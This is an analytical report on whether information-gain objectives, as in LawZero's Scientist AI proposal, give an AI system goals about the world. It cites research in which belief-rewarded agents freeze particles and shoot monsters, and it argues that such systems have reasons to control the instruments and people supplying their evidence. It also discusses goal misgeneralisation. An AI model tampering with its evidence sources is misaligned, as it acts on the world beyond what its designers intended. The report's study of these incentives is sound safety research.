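# Is an objective defined over a system's own beliefs a goal about the world?

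## How a system can be built to seek information

Bayesian experimental design is a statistical method for calculating which experiment to run. An investigator assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, works out how each available experiment would be likely to shift those probabilities, and runs the one she expects to leave her least uncertain. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports successes for the method in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering. Several AI systems now take the investigator's place. Such a system maximises a belief objective, which is calculated from the system's own probabilities and rises when its uncertainty falls. An ordinary reward, or state reward, depends instead on the state of the world and the action taken, as when a chess program is rewarded for checkmating its opponent.

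### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a laboratory has two rival theories of how a drug works, A and B, and exactly one is true. Before any test, the laboratory's system assigns each theory a probability of one half. These probabilities are its prior. The system can request an assay, a chemical test that reads either positive or negative. To learn from the reading, it also needs a likelihood model, which gives the probability of each reading under each theory. A good assay might read positive with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true.

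The assay result is positive. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of that result under the theory, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. It then divides both numbers by their total, 0.5, so that they sum to one. The system now assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. These probabilities are its posterior, and they serve as the prior for the next test.

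Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. Its formula, in bits, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the hypotheses. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The laboratory's system starts at 1 bit. The positive reading changes its probabilities to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which lowers the entropy by 0.531 bits, to 0.469. A negative reading would have lowered it by the same amount but favored B.

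### Expected information gain

Before the test the system does not know which reading it will get, so it has to average over both. The expected information gain of an experiment x about an unknown θ, with possible outcomes y, is the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the posterior:

EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E[H[p(θ | y, x)]]

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) derived the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He meant it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast between optimisation, which they call goal-seeking, and experimental design, which they call information-seeking. Their regret function measures how far an outcome falls short of the desired one, and for experimental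 design they set it to zero for every outcome.

A poor assay, positive with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B, shows how the measure ranks experiments.

| Assay | Positive if A is true | Positive if B is true | Entropy before | Expected entropy after | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Poor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.971 bits | 0.029 bits |

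A system that maximises expected information gain will choose the good assay, which is expected to yield about eighteen times as much information as the poor one.

Calculating how much the true theory would reveal about the reading gives the same figure. On the system's prior, the good assay is equally likely to read positive or negative, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knew which theory was true would still face 0.469 bits, because the assay errs one time in ten. The difference is again 0.531 bits. This quantity is the mutual information between the theory and the reading. It is the same in both directions, but is often easier to compute in this one. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose a language model's questions in a game of Twenty Questions. In the paper's illustration, the model is trying to identify a famous man. If it asks whether he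 prefers thrash metal to death metal, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.89 bits, and would still be 0.88 bits if the model already knew who he was, so the question provides an expected 0.01 bits of information. Asking whether he is European provides 0.80 bits. Choosing questions this way raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the model for its next question.

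The information gain a system expects from an experiment, calculated from its own beliefs, is never negative, but a single result can leave it less certain than before. Suppose the first reading was positive and the system considers running the good assay a second time, with errors independent of the first. Another positive, which it expects with probability 0.82, would raise the probability of A to about 0.988. A negative would return both hypotheses to one half and raise the entropy from 0.469 to 1 bit. The second run would still reduce entropy by 0.211 bits on average.

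All of these numbers depend on the likelihood model. If the reagent has spoiled and the assay now gives random results, a system that still models it at 0.9 and 0.1 will compute a value of 0.531 bits, run the test, and become 90 per cent confident in one theory because of a random result. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that generates the data. They consider this arguably unavoidable, since the calculation concerns data that nobody has gathered yet.

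### The choice of target

A designer has to choose the target, the quantity the system is uncertain about, because the formula leaves θ unspecified. Rainforth and colleagues point out that almost any quantity will do, including the parameters of a model, the location of a function's maximum or the system's own future predictions. A careless choice can make the objective useless. Suppose the laboratory's designer wants to know which theory is true but makes the target the reading of the assay. Under the system's prior, every assay in the example has a 50% chance of reading positive, so each one resolves exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about its own reading. The good assay, the poor one and the spoiled one therefore all score the same.

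Targets also differ in whether the system can change them. An experiment can't change which theory is true, but a system may be able to change where a moving object goes. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in a field with a goat that wanders in and out of view. If the agent's objective is low uncertainty about where the goat is at each moment, it can go and look. If its objective is to keep its beliefs concentrated on the same few states over a long period, it does better to find the goat and build a fence around it.

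Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents in simulated environments where their only reward was computed from their own beliefs. One environment had two rooms, an empty one and one full of moving particles that an agent could freeze. Another was a shooting game with approaching monsters. Agents rewarded for gaining information about the current state sought out the moving objects, watched them, and mostly left them alone. Agents rewarded for keeping each new belief close to the average of their beliefs so far froze the particles and shot the monsters. In a third environment, an agent rewarded for both stability and information gain pinned a bouncing box against a wall without freezing it. The researchers suspect it did this because a box that still moved a little kept providing information.

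Even the plain information-gain reward can favour interference when the target is changeable. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent may set off chaotic events that it only partly understands, because it learns more from watching them than from standing still. If the target is fixed, the system can no longer earn reward by disturbing it. However, fixing the target does not fix the evidence sources, meaning the instruments, datasets and people through which observations reach the system.

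### The Scientist AI experiment generator

The best-known proposal to build a powerful system along these lines is Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents with goals of their own. One component produces theories to explain data and gives each a probability, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. Yoshua Bengio now pursues the proposal at the institute LawZero. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), also at LawZero, describe the proposal's guiding idea in *The Scientist AI* as separating understanding from any preference about how the world unfolds.

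The 2025 proposal includes a generator that suggests experiments. It is more likely to sample an experiment with a higher expected information gain about the competing theories. Humans carry out or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the dataset, the probabilities of the theories change, and the cycle repeats. Scientist AI is also used as a guardrail to screen out experiments that look dangerous or unethical.

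There are too many possible experiments to score them all. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 10⁶⁰ feasible small molecules in drug discovery alone. The generator is therefore a GFlowNet, a type of neural network that learns to sample objects in proportion to a reward. In the two-assay laboratory, a strictly proportional sampler would propose the good assay about 95% of the time and the poor one about 5%. Jain and colleagues prefer this spread to a single best answer because a reward in science is usually a rough measure of what the scientists want, and a varied list of candidates is less likely to miss something valuable that the reward scores too low.

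The reward for the generator comes from a second network, which estimates information gain and learns from synthetic data, without any real assays. To make one training example, the system samples a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator, a relevant theory from its posterior, and then an outcome of the experiment, assuming the theory is correct. The label is the logarithm of a ratio, which in the simplest version is the probability of that outcome under the sampled theory divided by its probability averaged over all the theories. With the good assay, the reading agrees with the sampled theory nine times in ten, and the label is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. Otherwise, the label is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. The average of these labels is 0.531 bits, the expected information gain, and a network fitted to enough of them by least squares will converge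 to that value.

Bengio and colleagues offer the generator as evidence that research may not require AI agents. But the generator learns from a reward, and that reward is an objective defined over the system's own beliefs.

Smaller systems that choose experiments by expected information gain already exist. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of choosing among sixteen past experiments, whose results were hidden, to test a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene. Choosing the first experiment by expected information gain reduced one trained model's uncertainty by 0.155 bits of entropy on average, compared with at most 0.062 bits when language models named an experiment directly and 0.023 bits when the choice was random. Judged by the probability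 that the trained model gave to the correct answer as experiments accumulated, the method needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed the frontier model Claude Opus 5, so a large advantage in reducing uncertainty need not mean an equally large advantage in accuracy.

### What a system is trained on and what it pursues

Igoe and colleagues built a system in which one model supplies the probabilities and a separate procedure chooses the experiments. The model was trained with a scoring rule that rewards accurate forecasts, and was never rewarded for picking informative experiments. When they asked one version directly to pick, it did no better than the other prompted models. The separate procedure computes the expected gain of each candidate experiment and chooses the one with the largest, so anyone who reads it can see what it maximises.

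Matters are less clear when the objective enters through training. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites earlier work that optimises a language model's questions with an information-gain reward the model computes itself. Its own method trains models to imitate a Bayesian agent whose questions maximise expected information gain. The trained models did not transfer the skill to tasks left out of their training, which suggests that they learned to handle particular puzzles and did not acquire a general aim of reducing uncertainty.

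A training objective shapes what a system becomes. A goal, in the sense that matters for safety, is something the finished system's choices work towards, and it can differ from the training objective. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves as intended throughout training but has learned a different goal that becomes apparent only in deployment. A generator trained on information gain might learn to pursue information, or it might merely learn to propose experiments that resemble ones that scored well before. Conversely, a goal-directed process might arise inside a network that training rewarded only for accuracy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still has to answer this objection, even though its design forbids training to favour a predictor for the effects of its predictions. An argument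 about what a belief objective gives a system reason to do therefore applies directly to a system that pursues that objective, whether through an explicit search or because training has instilled it. For a system that was merely trained on the objective, the argument needs a further premise about what the training produced.

The question is whether a capable system that pursues a belief objective has reasons to act on the world beyond the experiments its designers intended, especially on the instruments and people that supply its evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 proposal that a system designing real experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information gain. One view is that a belief objective differs in kind from a state reward because it ranks states of knowledge, regardless of how the world turns out. Another is that it is an ordinary reward in different notation,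 since a system's beliefs can count as part of the state it acts on. A third view is that the objective is partly about the world, to the extent that it requires the system's beliefs to be true as well as certain.

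## The case that the objective differs in kind from a reward

People who think a belief objective differs in kind from a state reward can cite a theorem of probability and LawZero's definition of a goal. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau adds an argument about where rewards come from.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A Bayesian system cannot expect an experiment to move its beliefs in any particular direction. Before the experiment, it can list the posteriors it might end up with and weight each one by the probability of the outcome that would produce it. The average equals the prior. For a hypothesis θ and possible outcomes y:

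E[p(θ | y)] = Σ p(y) × [p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y)] = p(θ) Σ p(y | θ) = p(θ)

The first step is to write out each posterior by Bayes' rule. The p(y) terms then cancel, and the remaining sum is 1 because some outcome has to occur under any hypothesis.

In the two-theory laboratory, the good assay's two equally likely readings would move the probability of A from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, which average to 0.5. The poor assay would move it to 0.6 or 0.4, which also average to 0.5. The average still equals the current probability when the two readings are not equally likely, as is the case after one positive reading from the good assay. A second positive, with probability 0.82, would raise the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.988, and a negative, with probability 0.18, would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by how likely each reading is, the average is 0.9. AI safety researchers usually call this result conservation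 of expected evidence, and the Alignment Forum has a wiki entry on it titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

Even after a long run of evidence in one direction, the probability an analyst should expect to assign later equals the one they assign now. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyst who gives even odds to two hypotheses about a series of trials. The first is that success and failure are equally likely, and the second is that the chance of success could be anything. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis to 16/19, or about 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, while a failure would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 16/19. The same is true whether the analyst looks ahead to the next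 observation or to the next hundred billion.

Statisticians call such a process a martingale and use it to model a fair game. Just as no betting system beats a fair game, no plan for when to stop an inquiry changes the probability an honest Bayesian expects to end up with. Suppose the laboratory's system planned to repeat the good assay until the probability of A passed 0.95. It would be certain to reach that threshold eventually if A is true, and would have a 1 in 81 chance of ever reaching it if B is true. Starting from even odds, its overall chance of reaching the threshold is about 51 per cent.

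The system can still expect to become more certain, since entropy falls by the same amount whether the probability of A moves from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1. If its reward were instead its own probability for A, every experiment would have an expected reward of 0.5, so the system could not raise its expected reward by choosing among them.

An observer who already knows which theory is true does expect the system's beliefs to move towards it. The good assay takes the probability of the true theory to 0.82 on average, whether that theory is A or B. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* explains why the two averages must match whenever two models start at even odds, even if the test is more accurate under one model than the other. For example, an assay that reads positive with probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B takes the probability of the true theory to 0.69 on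 average in either case. The averages match because the average probability given to B when A is true equals the average probability given to A when B is true.

All this assumes that the system cannot change the target. A system asked where a goat is could build a fence to make it more likely that the goat is inside, and the theorem does not rule that out. The theorem also covers only what the system expects under its own likelihood model. If the assay has jammed and always reads positive, but the system does not know this, it will expect no drift in its probability for A. Anyone who knows about the jam can predict that this probability will rise to 0.9 and then to 0.988.

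Language models don't behave like exact Bayesians either. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting opinion predicts how its opinion will change as it reasons. They used forecasting questions, contested claims from an internet debating forum, and conference decisions on whether to accept papers. A second model rated the confidence expressed at the start and end of each piece of reasoning. They then regressed the change in confidence on its starting value, which should give a slope of zero for a Bayesian. They found nonzero slopes across models, subjects and prompts, with opinions tending to move further in the direction they already leaned.

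A predictable change in belief does not by itself prove bad updating. A reasoner that started out underconfident would also drift towards its first leaning as good evidence came in, but it would become more accurate. He and colleagues instead found that a steeper slope went with lower accuracy on the forecasting questions. A designer who computes information gain from a language model's probabilities therefore has to check whether the system favours a particular answer.

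### Swapping the labels

An exact Bayesian with a fixed target is neutral between answers. LawZero's definition of a goal can be used to argue that such a system has no goal. Fornasiere and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if, other things equal, it "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another". A chess engine, their first example, qualifies because it prefers winning to losing.

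Their second example is a classifier, a program that gives a probability to each class a case might belong to. Under the standard training objective, log likelihood, the classifier loses more points the less probability it gave the right class. Fornasiere and colleagues say that this classifier has no goal, since the objective follows naturally from making observations. If the trainers artificially give one class double weight, the classifier has a preference. When two classes are equally likely, the standard classifier scores best by reporting 0.5 for each, while the double-weighted one scores best by reporting 0.67 for the favoured class.

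Information gain passes the same test. Written out in full, it is a sum over every pairing of a theory with a reading:

EIG = Σ p(θ) p(y | θ) log₂ [p(y | θ) / p(y)]

The good assay has four such pairings. Swapping the names of A and B, or rewiring the display so that "positive" appears as "negative", reorders the four terms but leaves their total at 0.531 bits. A reward attached to one of the theories does change, such as a company's patent that pays 1 if A is true and nothing if B is.

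| Quantity | A at 0.9, B at 0.1 | A at 0.1, B at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy removed, starting from even odds | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Expected payment from the patent | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Unlike the company, an information seeker does not care which column it ends up in, so it has no motive to hide a result that counts against A or to drop a line of research that might support B. Human research often goes wrong in these ways, so this is a substantial point in the defenders' favour.

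The definition of a goal has changed slightly. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues described a goal as an "(arbitrary) choice" between the goal and its negation. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues dropped "arbitrary" and contrasted a goal with any plausible alternative, including its negation. Under either definition, an information seeker appears to have made no choice, at least while the only outcomes being compared are answers to its question.

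However, LawZero does not draw that conclusion. Fornasiere and colleagues apply the definition to an estimator, which only reports probabilities. They imagine it facing two theories that fit all past observations equally well. The estimator averages over both and, unlike an information seeker, has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world".

LawZero allows for something similar in the 2026 safety paper. Bengio and colleagues discuss a component that learns when to search a database or run code for their Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that assigns probabilities. They would count an improvement in the Predictor's training objective as success for this component, but not an effect on the wider world. That objective measures how far the Predictor is from the exact Bayesian posterior. A component trained this way would seek a more faithful calculation, not necessarily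 greater certainty, because the exact posterior may itself be uncertain. Using LawZero's definition to defend an information seeker therefore extends it to a type of system that LawZero keeps separate from its estimator.

### A goal that needs no teacher

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from reward, though no real computer could run it in full. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau pointed out that AIXI's rewards have to come from some "teacher", who uses them to define the task, and concluded that AIXI is not fully autonomous. In the 2014 journal version, he added that AIXI is therefore arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

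His alternative was the knowledge-seeking agent, an idealised Bayesian agent whose only utility is what it learns about its environment. He placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that takes no actions. The agent sets out "simply" to explore its whole world in the best possible way, rather than to maximise "arbitrary rewards". The underlying intuition was older, and Auer, Lim and Watkins (2011), in *Models for Autonomously Motivated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who held that an agent should be interested in observations that reduce its uncertainty. Auer, Lim and Watkins had in mind how animals and infants explore with a purpose of their own.

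If this is right, an information objective is special because it does not encode anybody's wishes. A teacher could have rewarded AIXI for stacking blocks or for knocking them down, and the same mathematics would have applied. The argument is that finding out how the world works has no such arbitrary opposite. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau added that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked by manipulation. An agent that seizes control of its reward signal still gets the reward, whereas a system that knowingly jams its own assay on positive learns nothing from the reading.

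The argument removes the teacher from the reward, but the designer still has to choose the agent's prior and its horizon function, which fixes how much each future step counts. Orseau's proof that the agent behaves optimally in the long run covers only a certain class of horizon functions. The designer also has to choose what counts as knowledge, which can change how the agent explores. In simulations reported in Aslanides's *AIXIJS* (2016), agents of Orseau's 2011 type, which seek observations they cannot predict, got stuck pursuing random noise, while a later type that maximises information gain explored normally.

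A larger difficulty with using Orseau's argument to show that an information seeker has no goal is that Orseau himself calls exploration "the goal of this agent". He claims that this goal is not arbitrary, but a non-arbitrary goal is still a goal. He was also trying to define an agent so complete that it would need no instruction, whereas LawZero is trying to build a system that is not an agent.

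The goal probably also has an opposite, since a designer can negate the formula and get a system that avoids learning. LawZero's estimator is another alternative, because it acts neither to settle a question nor to avoid settling it. A designer who builds an information seeker has chosen it over both alternatives.

### A working assay and a broken one

Swapping the labels shows that the system is neutral between theories and between readings, but the swap does not involve the state of the instrument. Applying LawZero's test to the instrument is this report's own analysis, and LawZero might dispute it.

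Suppose the assay's reagent spoils unless it is refrigerated. If the refrigerator is on, the assay works as before and the expected information gain is 0.531 bits. If it is off, the reagent spoils, the assay reads positive or negative at random, and a system that knows this expects to gain no information. Everything else is the same in both cases, including the true theory and the prior, and running the refrigerator has no downside for the system. If the system can work the switch, the objective alone gives it a reason to turn the refrigerator on.

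The system's preference for keeping the refrigerator on comes in degrees. Suppose there is a 20 per cent risk that the reagent has spoiled, and the system cannot tell from the reading. The assay then reads positive with probability 0.82 under A and 0.18 under B, and the expected gain falls to 0.320 bits. Removing the risk would raise the expected gain by 0.211 bits. The system still has no preference about which theory is true, since exchanging A and B throughout leaves all these numbers unchanged. It also expects its probability for A to average 0.5 whether the refrigerator is on or off, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

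In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn of the same pattern in an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, because a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable. Like information gain, accuracy does not itself favour rain or sunshine, since correct forecasts of either score equally well if made with equal confidence. But a system that maximised accuracy would still have reason to prefer steady weather.

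The formal version of LawZero's symmetry test has a similar gap. It checks whether a predictor's answers stay the same when the future is reshuffled in ways that leave the prior unchanged. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. Exchanging up and down leaves this set-up unchanged. A predictor with the same symmetry cannot drive the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5. It can drive the number to 0, however, because the exchange leaves 0 where it is, just as swapping A and B leaves a working assay unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not rule out targets of this kind.

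LawZero's definition involves breaking an a priori symmetry, and a defender might object that a working assay and a broken one were never symmetrical, because only the working one gives a reading that depends on the truth. The formal test partly supports this objection. Bengio and colleagues say that merely swapping an event with its negation will rarely qualify as a symmetry, since a valid reshuffling has to preserve the logic of the entire world. Swapping "working" with "broken" would not qualify.

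But if the test requires an exact symmetry, it fails to detect many ordinary goals. A robot whose job is to keep a warehouse full plainly has a goal, yet a full warehouse and an empty one are not mirror images either, since they differ in weight, fire risk and what the owner can sell. If a defender reads the definition loosely, the preference for a working assay counts as a goal, and if they read it strictly, passing the test is little evidence of whether a system has one.

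### Whether a preference for evidence is enough

The defender's better reply is to grant the preference but argue that it is minor. On this view, the preference concerns only how evidence arrives, and it is the same whatever the inquiry finds. Finding out whether A or B is true takes a working assay either way, so wanting the assay to work does not commit the system to either conclusion. Similarly, a judge can want the witnesses to turn up without being biased toward any verdict.

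The arithmetic gives some support to the claim of thinness. The system can never expect to gain more information about a fixed target than the uncertainty it has left. The expected gain from the good assay falls from 0.531 bits on the first run to 0.211 after one positive reading and 0.030 after two. The value of a working refrigerator shrinks with it, and reaches zero if the system becomes certain. Few ordinary rewards fade in this way. A company that profits from its patent, for example, will usually want the profits to continue.

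This bound depends on the choice of target. An agent choosing between two equally likely theories can learn at most one bit about which is true. A knowledge-seeking agent takes its whole environment as the target, so it may have more to learn for as long as it exists. Orseau et al. show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that such an agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. This amounts to a lasting preference for situations where it can still get evidence.

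In ordinary usage, a goal can be simply to learn something. Nagel (2023) explains in *Knowledge and surprise*, a set of lecture notes on curiosity, that to attribute an intrinsic desire for knowledge to an animal is to say that it wants knowledge for its own sake, not merely as a way to "other primary rewards" such as food. The word "other" implies that knowledge is itself a primary reward. A rat that presses a lever to see what happens has an aim, even if it has no preference about what it will see. By the same standard, so does a system that turns on a refrigerator to learn something.

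The defender is right that the preference is the same whatever the inquiry finds, but this shows only that the system is impartial between the answers. The judge is impartial in the same sense, and she can have a reluctant witness arrested. How far an information seeker would go depends on what it needs to get its evidence. In the laboratory, that includes the refrigerator, the power supply and the technician who runs the assay, so the objective gives the system a reason to care about the condition of each until its question is answered.

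## The case that it is an ordinary reward in other notation

A weather forecaster whose bonus depends on accuracy needs working instruments but has no stake in whether it rains. The same is true of a system that seeks information. For a large class of belief objectives, a designer can replace the objective with a reward for accurate reports about the world, and the system will still choose the same experiments. On this view, a belief objective is a state reward written without mentioning the reports.

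### Using the belief as the state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models a system that has to act without seeing the whole situation. The world is in some state s, which the system cannot observe directly. The system takes an action a and earns a reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the system receives an observation that carries some information about the new state. In the laboratory, the hidden state is the true theory, which never changes, the actions are the assays, and the observations are their readings.

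The system cannot base its choices on a state it does not know, but it can base them on its belief b, the probabilities it currently gives to the possible states. Nothing else in its history would help it predict what comes next. Each observation turns one belief into another by Bayes' rule, so a planner can restate the whole problem with beliefs in place of states. The reward for a belief is then the average of the state reward:

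ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a)

Any planner of this kind therefore calculates with a reward defined on its own beliefs, even if its designer cares only about the world. The company's patent, which pays 1 if A is true, is worth 0.9 at a belief of 0.9 in A and 0.5 at a belief of 0.5. A graph of its value against the belief is a straight line. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) distinguishes state rewards, which must be linear in the belief, from belief-dependent rewards, which can be any function of it.

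A state reward averaged over the belief is linear in the probabilities, but negative entropy is not. Negative entropy is −0.469 when the probability of A is either 0.9 or 0.1. A straight line through those two points would also give −0.469 at even odds, where negative entropy is −1. For this kind of reason, Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023) say in *No Compromise in Solution Quality* that no such average yields an entropy. They are right about a single fixed reward, but the argument for equivalence avoids this problem by giving the system one more thing to do.

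### Paying for an accurate report

Suppose that after the test the system files a report q that assigns a probability to each theory. Once the true theory s is known, the laboratory gives the system a reward of log₂ q(s), called the log score. The score is 0 if q gave s a probability of 1, −1 if it gave 1/2, and −3.32 if it gave 1/10. This is a state reward because it depends only on the true state and the system's action, filing q.

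To find the best report, take the average payment under the system's own belief b, then add and subtract Σ b(s) log₂ b(s):

Σ b(s) log₂ q(s) = −H(b) − D(b‖q), where D(b‖q) = Σ b(s) log₂ [b(s) / q(s)]

The quantity D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from b. It is never negative, because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average: Σ b(s) log₂ [q(s) / b(s)] ≤ log₂ Σ q(s) = 0. It is zero only when q equals b. The system therefore does best to report exactly what it believes, and its expected payment is then minus its entropy:

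−H(b) = max over q of Σ b(s) log₂ q(s)

A system that believes A with probability 0.9 has an expected score of −0.469 if it honestly reports 0.9. Reporting 0.99 would lower the expected score to −0.677, and reporting 0.5 would lower it to −1.

The two assays can now be compared without mentioning entropy. Before any test, the best report is even odds, which scores −1 whichever theory is true. After a reading from the good assay, the best report puts 0.9 on the theory that the reading favours. That theory is true nine times in ten, and the report then scores −0.152; otherwise it scores −3.322. The average is −0.469, so the test raises the expected score by 0.531. After a reading from the poor assay, the best report puts 0.6 on the favoured theory, scoring −0.737 six times in ten and −1.322 four times in ten. The average is −0.971, an improvement of 0.029. These improvements exactly equal the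 two assays' expected information gains.

The match also holds for a series of tests. When the target is fixed, the gains from successive tests add up to the total fall in entropy, so a system that maximises its total information gain behaves like one that will receive a single log score for its final report. In expectation, seeking certainty is the same as trying to make an accurate report about the world. A forecaster judged by the log score would also value a working refrigerator at 0.531 bits.

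### Prediction actions

For any fixed report q, the expected log score plotted against the belief is a straight line, as is the value of the patent. If we plot the lines for every possible report, negative entropy is the curve that runs along the top of them. Each line touches the curve at the belief for which its report is honest.

The same construction works for every smooth convex function of the belief, meaning one where a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. At each belief, such a function equals the height of its highest tangent. A tangent is linear in the belief, so its height is the expected value of its heights at the corners, where the system is certain of one state. Those corner heights are therefore the state rewards for one extra action, and choosing the action with the highest expected reward amounts to choosing the tangent that is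 highest at the current belief.

Researchers in robot planning reached this result in stages. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues introduced a POMDP in which the designer sets the reward directly on the belief. Their motivating example was a search for a hidden object. The searcher can locate the object without seeing it, by ruling out every other place, but a reward that depends only on the object's position and the searcher's moves does not register that success. They proved that if the reward is convex in the belief, so is the value of the best plan. They also proved that a finite set of tangents approximates a convex reward with a bounded error, which shrinks as the tangent points become denser. The proof covers even negative entropy, whose slope becomes infinite at certainty.

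They anticipated the objection that "acquiring information is always a means, not an end", and that a properly stated problem would therefore always have a state reward. They replied that designers sometimes separate looking for information from using it, as when they surveil an area without yet knowing what will turn up or how they would respond. That reply is about how people divide up work, so the information may still have a use that the designer left out of the problem.

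Spaan, Veiga and Lima (2015), in *Decision-theoretic Planning under Uncertainty with Information Rewards for Active Cooperative Perception*, presented a framework that rewards an agent for reaching a certain level of belief about some feature of the world, and tried it on real surveillance robots. They kept the state reward and added actions that are predictions. In the simplest case there is one prediction for each state, and the agent earns 1 for naming the true state and 0 for naming any other. A searcher who has ruled out every place but one can earn the reward by naming the one that remains.

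A designer can use rewards to set how confident a system must be before it names a theory. Suppose the laboratory gives a reward of 1 for naming the right theory, −4 for naming the wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. Naming a theory with probability p then has an expected reward of p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. The system will therefore name a theory when it is more than 80 per cent sure of it, although the rewards depend only on its answer and on which theory is right.

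Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, proved that the framework that rewards beliefs is equivalent to the one that rewards predictions. For any policy and any belief reward made of finitely many tangents, they construct a problem with prediction actions in which the corresponding policy has the same value from every starting belief. The construction also works in reverse, as long as the policy always makes the prediction with the highest expected reward. In their worked example, tangents to negative entropy at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 give rewards of about −0.35 for a correct prediction and −1.21 for a wrong one. These are close to the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3, as the log-score identity requires.

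Matching entropy exactly would require infinitely many tangents, and using only a few can distort the values. A system allowed to report only 0.3 or 0.7 would value the good assay at 0.489 bits instead of 0.531, and the poor one at 0.122 bits instead of 0.029. It would still choose the good assay, but would value it about four times as much as the poor one instead of eighteen times. Adding more tangents brings the values as close to the exact ones as the designer likes.

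### Uncertainty as the cost of a worse decision

Economists and statisticians reached a similar conclusion by asking how much worse a decision-maker does without knowing something. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (1962), the statistician Morris DeGroot let any concave (dome-shaped) function of the belief, such as entropy, measure uncertainty. He defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in that function.

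Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, asked which of these measures correspond to a stake that somebody could have in the world. They define the cost of uncertainty in a decision problem as the expected payoff of someone who learns the true state before acting, minus the expected payoff of someone who has to act on the current belief:

C(b) = E[max over a of u(a, s)] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

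The cost of uncertainty in a decision is how much more someone would expect to earn if they knew the truth before choosing. If they earn 1 for naming the right one of two theories, the cost is 0.5 at even odds and 0.1 when they give one theory a probability of 0.9. If they report their beliefs and are scored by the log score, they earn 0 when they know the truth and expect −H(b) when they hold belief b, so the cost is the entropy H(b). For someone who estimates a number and loses the square of the error, the cost is the variance. Frankel and Kamenica prove that every concave function of beliefs that is zero at certainty is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem.

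Some natural-looking objectives fail the test. A designer might reward a system for how far each result moves its belief, measured as plain distance. Starting from even odds, one run of the good assay moves the probability of A by 0.4. Two results read together also move it by 0.4 on average. They agree with probability 0.82, which takes it to 0.988 or 0.012, and otherwise they leave it at one half. If the system reads the same two results one at a time, the expected total movement is 0.544, because a second result that returns the belief to one half counts as further progress. A system with this reward would open its results separately even though doing so would not improve any decision. Frankel and Kamenica show that no distance of this kind is the value of information for any decision-maker. Entropy passes the test, because two runs of the good assay remove 0.742 bits on average whether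 the system reads them together or apart.

### Why free evidence does not hurt

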